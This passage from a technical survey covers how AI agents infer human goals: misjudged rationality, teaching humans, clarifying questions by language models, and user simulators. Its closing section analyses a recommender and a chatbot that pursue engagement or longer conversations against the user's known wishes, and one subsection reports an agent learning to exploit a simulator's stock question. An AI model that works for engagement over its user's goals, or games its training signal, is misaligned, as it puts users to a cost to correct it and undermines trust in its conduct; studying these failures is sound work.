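In their 2018 study, Ho and colleagues showed the same 464 demonstrations to new participants, who had to judge which colours were safe. Demonstrations from the teaching group raised the odds of a correct judgment by about 50%. Telling participants that the demonstrator was trying to teach them raised the odds by a further 14%, with no sign that this effect depended on whether the demonstrator really was teaching. People may draw weaker conclusions from the belief that someone is teaching than the pedagogic agent does.

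### Expecting too much reliability

An agent can also misjudge β, which is how reliably the human chooses. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues find in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose a human wants either tea or coffee, with the wanted drink worth 1 and the other 0, and makes five choices with a true β of 1. They choose the wanted drink 73% of the time, so most of the five choices are wrong about one time in eight. If the wrong drink leads by three choices to two, an agent that assumes β = 1 gives the wrong goal a probability of 73%. An agent that assumes β = 5 gives it 99.3%. An agent that assumes β = 0.2 gives it only 55%, but needs a lead five times as large to become as sure of any goal as the agent that assumes β = 1.

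Ghosal and colleagues prove three results that help explain this asymmetry. If the human never errs, the true goal is among the best-fitting goals whatever β the agent assumes, so a low β doesn't make a wrong goal fit better than the true one. As the assumed β rises, the posterior concentrates on fewer goals. And after the human makes a choice whose reward is L below the best available, the likelihood of the true goal is at most exp(−βL), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

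In grid worlds with 1,000 candidate goals, one experiment compared an agent that always assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β. To provide data for the estimate, the simulated human pursued four goals that the agent already knew and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The agent then needed only five more pieces to work on the unknown goal, so estimating β took four times as much feedback as learning the goal. With very noisy humans, the agent that estimated β had much lower regret than the one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as an agent that knew the true value.

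The estimate also helped with some humans whose behavior doesn't exactly fit any value of β, such as those who undervalue later rewards. It didn't help with humans who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. An estimated β can make the agent more cautious, but it doesn't indicate the direction of the human's errors.

Underestimating the human's reliability (β) causes a separate problem when the agent chooses which kind of feedback to ask for. Comparisons are the most informative kind when the human is erratic, and demonstrations are when the human is reliable. In one test, the human was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and nearly random at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and an agent that assumed β = 1 for both chose its questions badly. In a study with seven people and deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations, estimating β for each kind of feedback helped most when the agent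 could choose between them.

Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, found that an agent can also read too much into which kind of feedback a human gives. A human who turns a robot off instead of correcting its path may just have been nearer the switch. In simulations, regret was high when the agent assumed the human had chosen the kind of feedback carefully but the human had chosen at random. When the human chose with some care, misjudging the degree of care mattered much less.

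### Which errors an agent can survive

No model of a human is exactly right, so the value of inferring goals from feedback depends on how much a small error in the model changes the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred goal.

For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a worst-case human for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible, however closely the model matches the human in every situation. The construction requires actions that vary continuously. Suppose a human steers at exactly 37.2 degrees, and the agent infers the goal that best explains this angle. The human's true goal might be very different. When pursuing it, they might have an unusual preference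 for exactly 37.2 degrees but otherwise behave as the agent's model predicts. This preference covers such a narrow range of angles that it hardly changes the human's behaviour overall.

Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the actions the agent happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that the likelihood of each action has a single, rounded peak as the goal varies. For example, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn someone who already prefers it towards vanilla. Then

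average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the human's choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the human meets. c is larger when the peak is sharper. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so the bound shrinks steadily as the human model improves. However, the condition can fail even in a simple navigation task, and the result assumes that only one goal fits the demonstrations best.

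Hong and colleagues checked this with a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the agent has to infer where the pad is. The ten people who provided demonstrations tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an agent that expected near-perfect flying inferred the wrong location. As the researchers gradually shifted the agent's model towards one that imitated these people, the error in its estimate of the pad's position shrank without sudden jumps.

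In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for conditions that describe exactly which wrong assumptions are harmless for each standard human model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this to how far the inferred reward ends up from the true one, including when the agent has the wrong parameters.

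In the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is harmless if the agent has unlimited data and considers rewards of every size. An agent that assumes twice the true β infers rewards half as large, but the same behaviour is still best. The harm that Ghosal and colleagues found comes from having little data.

An agent that assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the reverse of a human's preference, and more data doesn't correct the error. Suppose a human repeatedly chooses between cake now, worth 1, and a hot meal one step later, worth 1.5. They discount steeply, with γ = 0.5, so the delayed meal is worth 0.75 to them and they usually take the cake. An agent that knows β and the value of the cake but assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the meal is worth 0.83. When both are ready at the same time, it serves the cake, even though the human would much prefer the meal.

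In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), misjudging how the human made choices harmed the agent's inferences far more than the human's irrationality did. An agent that knew how the human was irrational inferred the goal fairly well, and sometimes better than it would have from a rational human. An agent that always assumed a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10 did much worse. In one example, a human who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. The agent took this as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good as the distant one.

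### Inferring helpfulness along with the goal

Instead of assuming that the human is literal or pedagogic, the agent can treat this as a second unknown. It keeps a probability for every combination of a goal and a type of human, φ, and updates them together:

P(θ, φ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ, φ) × P(θ, φ)

*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) applies this to sorting screws. In each round, the human points to one short screw, and the agent has to work out the maximum length that counts as short. Some humans choose a short screw at random, while others choose one close to that maximum to show the agent where it is.

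In a simplified version without errors, ten screws lie in order from shortest to longest, and the number that count as short is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. A pedagogic human always points to the longest short screw. Suppose this is screw 4, and the agent wants to be 95% sure of the boundary.

| What the agent assumes | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| The human is pedagogic | 1 |
| Either type is equally likely | 3 |
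| The human is literal | 14 |

The agent that considers both types treats repeated pointing at the same screw as evidence that the human isn't choosing at random. If the human instead points to number 4 and then to number 6, this agent concludes that they are literal and keeps learning, while the agent that assumed a pedagogic human has no goal left that fits both choices.

In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, which included noise and averaged results over 100,000 simulated humans, the joint agent made fewer sorting errors than agents that assumed a single type. Even when it wrongly expected half of the humans to choose screws near the boundary and 90% did, it performed nearly as well as an agent that knew each human's type. An agent that averaged over the two types without updating their probabilities did worse than one that assumed the more common type.

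How much joint inference saves depends on whether the two types behave differently in the task. In the park, they behave identically when the grass is off limits. An agent that initially considers the two types equally likely assigns "the grass is fine" a probability of 1/(1 + 2ⁿ⁺¹) after n pavement walks, so it needs six walks instead of seven.

The agent could learn more about the human in another park, where it already knows that the grass is fine. Seven grass walks in a row there would bring the probability that the human is literal below 1%. After that, the agent would need only one pavement walk in each new park where the grass is off limits, five fewer than it would otherwise need. The seven walks therefore reduce the total only if there are at least two such parks and the human keeps teaching in the same way. Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's strategy is fixed, and suggest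 giving less weight to old evidence if that strategy might change.

People may reason in a similar way. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) describe an observer who is unsure whether someone is reaching for the cookies or showing the observer where they are. The observer has to infer the person's intention and beliefs about the cookies together. They compare this with deciding how much to trust someone when unsure of both their knowledge and their helpfulness.

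The joint method can only choose among the types of human on its list, and a longer list isn't always better. If the list includes humans who pursue the opposite of every goal, behaviour alone can't distinguish a goal from its reverse. Learning the human model from scratch isn't easy either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier attempt to learn the model and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties.

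A model that predicts people's actions better may not help the agent infer their goals. When Milli and Dragan gave their pedagogic agent the mixed model, which predicted the teaching group's moves much more accurately, the agent did not identify more goals. They also prove with a small example that better prediction can make inference worse.

Suppose someone records a human on nine mornings and knows each time whether they wanted tea or coffee.

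| | Picks up the teapot | Opens the cupboard | Picks up the coffee jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted tea (3 mornings) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wanted coffee (6 mornings) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B also matches them for tea, but it wrongly predicts that a human who wants coffee opens the cupboard two thirds of the time and picks up the jar one third of the time. The recorded behaviour is four times as probable under model A as under model B.

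Only the cupboard leaves the human's goal ambiguous. If the agent's prior is 50% for each drink, model A keeps coffee at 50% when the cupboard opens, while model B raises it to 67%. The human wanted coffee on two of the three cupboard mornings, so model B is closer to the truth. Multiplying the probabilities each model gave to the drink the human wanted across all nine mornings gives 0.125 for model A and 0.148 for model B.

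Model B does better because its error offsets an error in the agent's prior, which treats the drinks as equally likely even though the human wanted coffee twice as often as tea. With the right prior, model A would also give coffee a 67% probability. Even when the prior is right, a model can be better at predicting behaviour without being better at inferring the goal, because many details of behaviour have nothing to do with the goal. For example, correctly predicting which hand the human uses improves a model's prediction score but doesn't help the agent infer which drink the human wants.

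One could choose the human model by how well it recovers known goals, but Milli and Dragan note that this is much harder to compute, because each adjustment to the model changes the comparison with every other goal. They suggest instead building agents that people find easier to teach. A literal agent may be a good start, since it already learns more from people who teach, and people only need to understand that it takes their actions at face value.

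## Goal inference in conversation with language models

Someone who asks an assistant for "ingredients for a cake" leaves out most of what the assistant needs to know, such as the flavour, the number of guests and any nut allergies. The methods in earlier sections start from a list of candidate goals or a set of weights to estimate. A language-model agent often has neither, so it has to generate candidate goals, judge how well each one fits the conversation, and then ask a question or act.

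*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected worth of the agent's best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected worth of its best action now. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the human wants tea and a 30% chance of coffee, and the right drink is worth 1. Bringing tea now is worth 0.7 on average, while asking first guarantees 1, so the question is worth 0.3. If the agent is already 95% sure, the question is worth only 0.05, which may not justify the interruption. Asking which cup to use is worth nothing if the human doesn't care, however uncertain the agent is about the answer.

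### Goals that nobody listed in advance

AssistanceZero could handle 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses because each was a grid of blocks, but goals expressed in words can't be represented that way. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the single fixed goal of an assistance game with a set of goals in ordinary language, which can grow, shrink or change as the human talks. They call this an open-universe assistance game. For example, a human might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine that to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" after the agent asks a question. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied.

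Computing an exact posterior over everything a person might say they want is intractable. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), approximates this posterior with a language model and is not guaranteed to find the right goals. Each round has up to four steps.

1. The agent chooses an action, such as asking a question, searching the shop or adding an item to the basket. Its prompt lists the sets of goals that look likely and, separately, the doubtful ones, which it may want to ask about.
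2. A language model reads the latest exchange and proposes new sets of goals, including some that the human has only implied.
3. The agent discards sets that have lost too many comparisons.
4. If the agent's last action was to talk, a language model compares a sample of 30% of the possible pairs of sets, judging which set in each pair is more likely given the conversation.

A set gets two winning points for each comparison it wins and two losing points for each one it loses. In a tie, both sets get a smaller win if both seem likely, or a smaller loss if neither does. With w winning points and l losing points, the set's estimated success rate is

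(w + 1) / (w + l + 2)

The agent acts on a set once this rate is at least 0.85 and the variance of the estimate is at most 0.02. Three clear wins without a loss are enough, since they give a rate of 7/8. After one clear loss, a set needs eight clear wins.

These rates are not a true posterior, because several sets can pass 0.85 at once. GOOD also relies on the language model's judgment instead of an explicit human model, so the designer can't easily tell whether the agent treats the human as literal or pedagogic.

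Ma and colleagues tested the comparison step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, each with 20 candidate answers. Comparing pairs of candidates found the right answer every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked 59% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 63% with GPT-4.1-mini. However, comparing pairs can only find the right answer if it is among the candidates. When a language model had to generate the candidates itself, the method succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 37% when GPT-5.4-mini simply answered the question.

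They then tested GOOD in full conversations about groceries, household chores, writing Python functions and fixing software problems. GPT-4o-mini played the human from a written profile, such as a busy manager with a nut allergy who likes lemon drizzle cake. The agents ran on small models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 families. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD completed the task at least as well as agents that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. The differences were smallest for groceries, where many baskets would suit the same person.

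GOOD usually took more rounds than the other agents, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions. Language models also did the scoring. Human raters ranked the methods similarly on a subset of the tasks, but no real person took part in the conversations.

### How many questions agents ask

If a request leaves out k independent details, each with two equally likely values, the agent needs k yes-or-no questions to be certain of them all. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for specifying tasks in computational science, uses similar logic. Its requests contain up to ten planted ambiguities or inconsistencies, and it allows 11 turns with one question per turn.

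*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask the right number of questions. In its benchmark, a simulated human asks an ambiguous question, such as where Fort Amsterdam is, when several forts have that name. The agent can ask up to five questions before answering. It earns 1 point for identifying the right meaning and loses points for the text it generates and for unhelpful exchanges. The researchers compare its score with that of a reference planner that knows the possible meanings but not which one is right. A normalised regret of 0 means the agent does as well as the planner, and 1 means it does no better than the best immediate answer.

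| Model | Right meaning | Average questions | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75% | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.0 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

These results are from July 2026, when some of the models were already old. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more than half of the planner's gain from asking questions. K2-Think V2 usually found the right meaning, but the drawbacks of its long conversations far outweighed the benefits.

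Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model could ask a simulated human one question per hidden detail, and its reward was the share of those details that appeared in its final description. Training raised this share from 28% to 78%. When the models couldn't ask questions, the trained one recovered 14% of the details and the untrained one 15%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guessing. When the trained model could choose when to stop asking, it asked too few questions and recovered less.

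The researchers then had 76 people use an image generator to reproduce photographs. An agent asked them questions, which they could stop answering at any time. They answered 2.8 questions per image with the trained agent and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained agent's images were closer to the originals. But its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so conversations averaged 267 words instead of 195. Rounds still took less time (440 seconds instead of 534). The number of questions is therefore an incomplete measure of human effort. People could see the photograph throughout, so the study doesn't cover humans who are still deciding what they want.

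An agent that learns from comparisons instead of open questions has to choose which options to show. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that carries objects such as a cup of coffee. The robot has already seen demonstrations, but the demonstrator ignored one or two features, such as the distance to a person. A standard agent treats the demonstrations as equally reliable for every feature, so it wastes its first comparisons correcting false conclusions. Merker and colleagues' agent keeps what the demonstrations showed about the other relevant features, starts again on the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks for the comparison it expects to be most informative.

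Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, this agent's reward was 13.0% higher than the standard agent's after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, who answered ten comparisons per task, the new prior increased the reward. Telling people which feature the robot was unsure about and asking them to focus on it also increased the reward, and combining this with the new prior worked best.

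Narrowing people's attention also has a drawback. The agent has to assume that β is zero for every feature it told them to ignore, so it can't learn from their answers how to balance the neglected feature against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward peaked after a few such comparisons and then fell.

### Humans who make the conversation harder

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulate four kinds of difficult customer. Some ask for things the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection. Some chat about other subjects and complain if the agent ignores them. Some get angry about delays and failures, and others send fragments such as "Book train, 2". All of them eventually give the agent the information it needs, so missing information doesn't explain why agents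 succeed less often with these customers. The table shows the percentage of travel and restaurant booking tasks that each agent completed.

| Agent | Cooperative | Asks for unavailable services | Goes off topic | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
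| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

These are older models, so the differences within each row matter more than the scores. Customers who went off topic did the most harm, cutting success by an average of 29% across these tasks and a second set about airlines and shops. They complained when agents ignored their chat, and the complaints used up the agents' limit of 30 steps. Agents spent more of their steps apologising when customers were angry. GPT-4.1-mini coped well with each behaviour alone, but its success fell to 76.1% when the customer both went off topic and sent incomplete messages.

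Training on difficult customers improved task completion. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, trained only on cooperative conversations completed 91.6% of tasks with cooperative customers but 61.2% with customers who asked for unavailable services. After training on all four difficult behaviours, it completed 93.5% and 85.7%, respectively.

Difficult humans can also lengthen a conversation without lowering the model's success rate. In Ta and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick asked an average of 1.6 questions when the human was cooperative, 2.0 when the human was vague and 2.5 when the human sometimes contradicted themselves, and its success rate stayed at about 77%. Qwen 3.5 Flash also asked more questions (1.1, 2.0 and 2.3 respectively), but its success rate fell from 71% to 67%.

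### Simulated humans are too helpful

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in a standard customer-service benchmark with 451 people. They scored 31 language-model simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled the people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and tended to change approach quietly instead of objecting to the agent's mistakes. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

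An agent trained with an overly helpful user simulator can learn habits that wouldn't work with people. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulator that revealed the next part of its hidden goal when asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The agent soon learned to ask little else. The researchers then switched to a stricter training simulator so that the agent had to ask specific questions.

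Another approach is to make simulated humans behave more like real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) automatically searches for instructions that make simulated humans behave like the people in recorded conversations, who vary in patience, clarity and willingness to share information. In blind tests, people judged these simulated humans to be real 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Agents trained with them had a 23% higher success rate with live people.

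Simulators can be useful for training without being accurate in every respect. Pranav M R and colleagues' agent learned only from simulated humans, yet it also helped real people. The simulated impatience was less realistic, because it set a random limit on the number of answers regardless of what the agent asked, whereas the researchers suspect that real people stop once they feel they have said enough. Training with impatient simulated humans gave no clear advantage, even when the agent later faced impatient ones.

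### When the agent wants attention

An agent may understand what the human wants and still pursue something else, such as keeping them engaged. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what it takes for the human to steer such a system. In one example, someone at work opens a music app to hear calm music. They also love a singer whose songs are distracting and keep them listening longer. They can decide deliberately whether to start listening, but impulse determines how long they continue. The app maximises listening time, and it recommends the singer by default because enough other people want to hear them.

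The human can show what they want by refusing the singer, but then they get nothing from that recommendation. Suppose calm music is worth 1 to them, the singer is worth 0.8, and their discount factor is γ. If they always accept the singer, their total is 0.8/(1 − γ). If they refuse once and the app then switches to calm music, their total is γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the human takes into account:

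1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

Here r_b is the value of the better option and r_a is the value of the tempting one. In this example the human has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer's value were 0.95, they would have to look more than 20 steps ahead, because each switch to calm music would gain them so little. A human who looks far enough ahead takes a fixed loss to steer the app. One who doesn't look far enough ahead keeps accepting the singer, and their regret grows with every recommendation. If enough other people share the human's preference and refuse the singer often enough, the app will recommend calm music from the start, and the human won't have to steer it.

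A small, costly signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the required horizon. Suppose the singer keeps people listening twice as long as calm music does. A human who clicks can still accept the singer almost half the time, because at that rate the singer brings the app slightly less listening time than calm music would. The click tells the app what they want, so they don't have to give up the singer completely to send the message. If the click costs c, and q is the listening time for calm music divided by that for the singer, the condition becomes

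1/(1 − γ) > (r_b − (q r_a − c)) / (r_b − r_a)

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the required horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. If the click cost 0.4, it would bring no benefit.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that charges by use, where an engineer wants a quick answer but the company earns more from a long conversation. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that people know how much they value each option and that the system has an accurate model of how each type of person behaves. The human gives up some reward to inform the system, much as a pedagogic human does in a cooperative game, but this system responds only because its reward depends on attention that the human can withhold.
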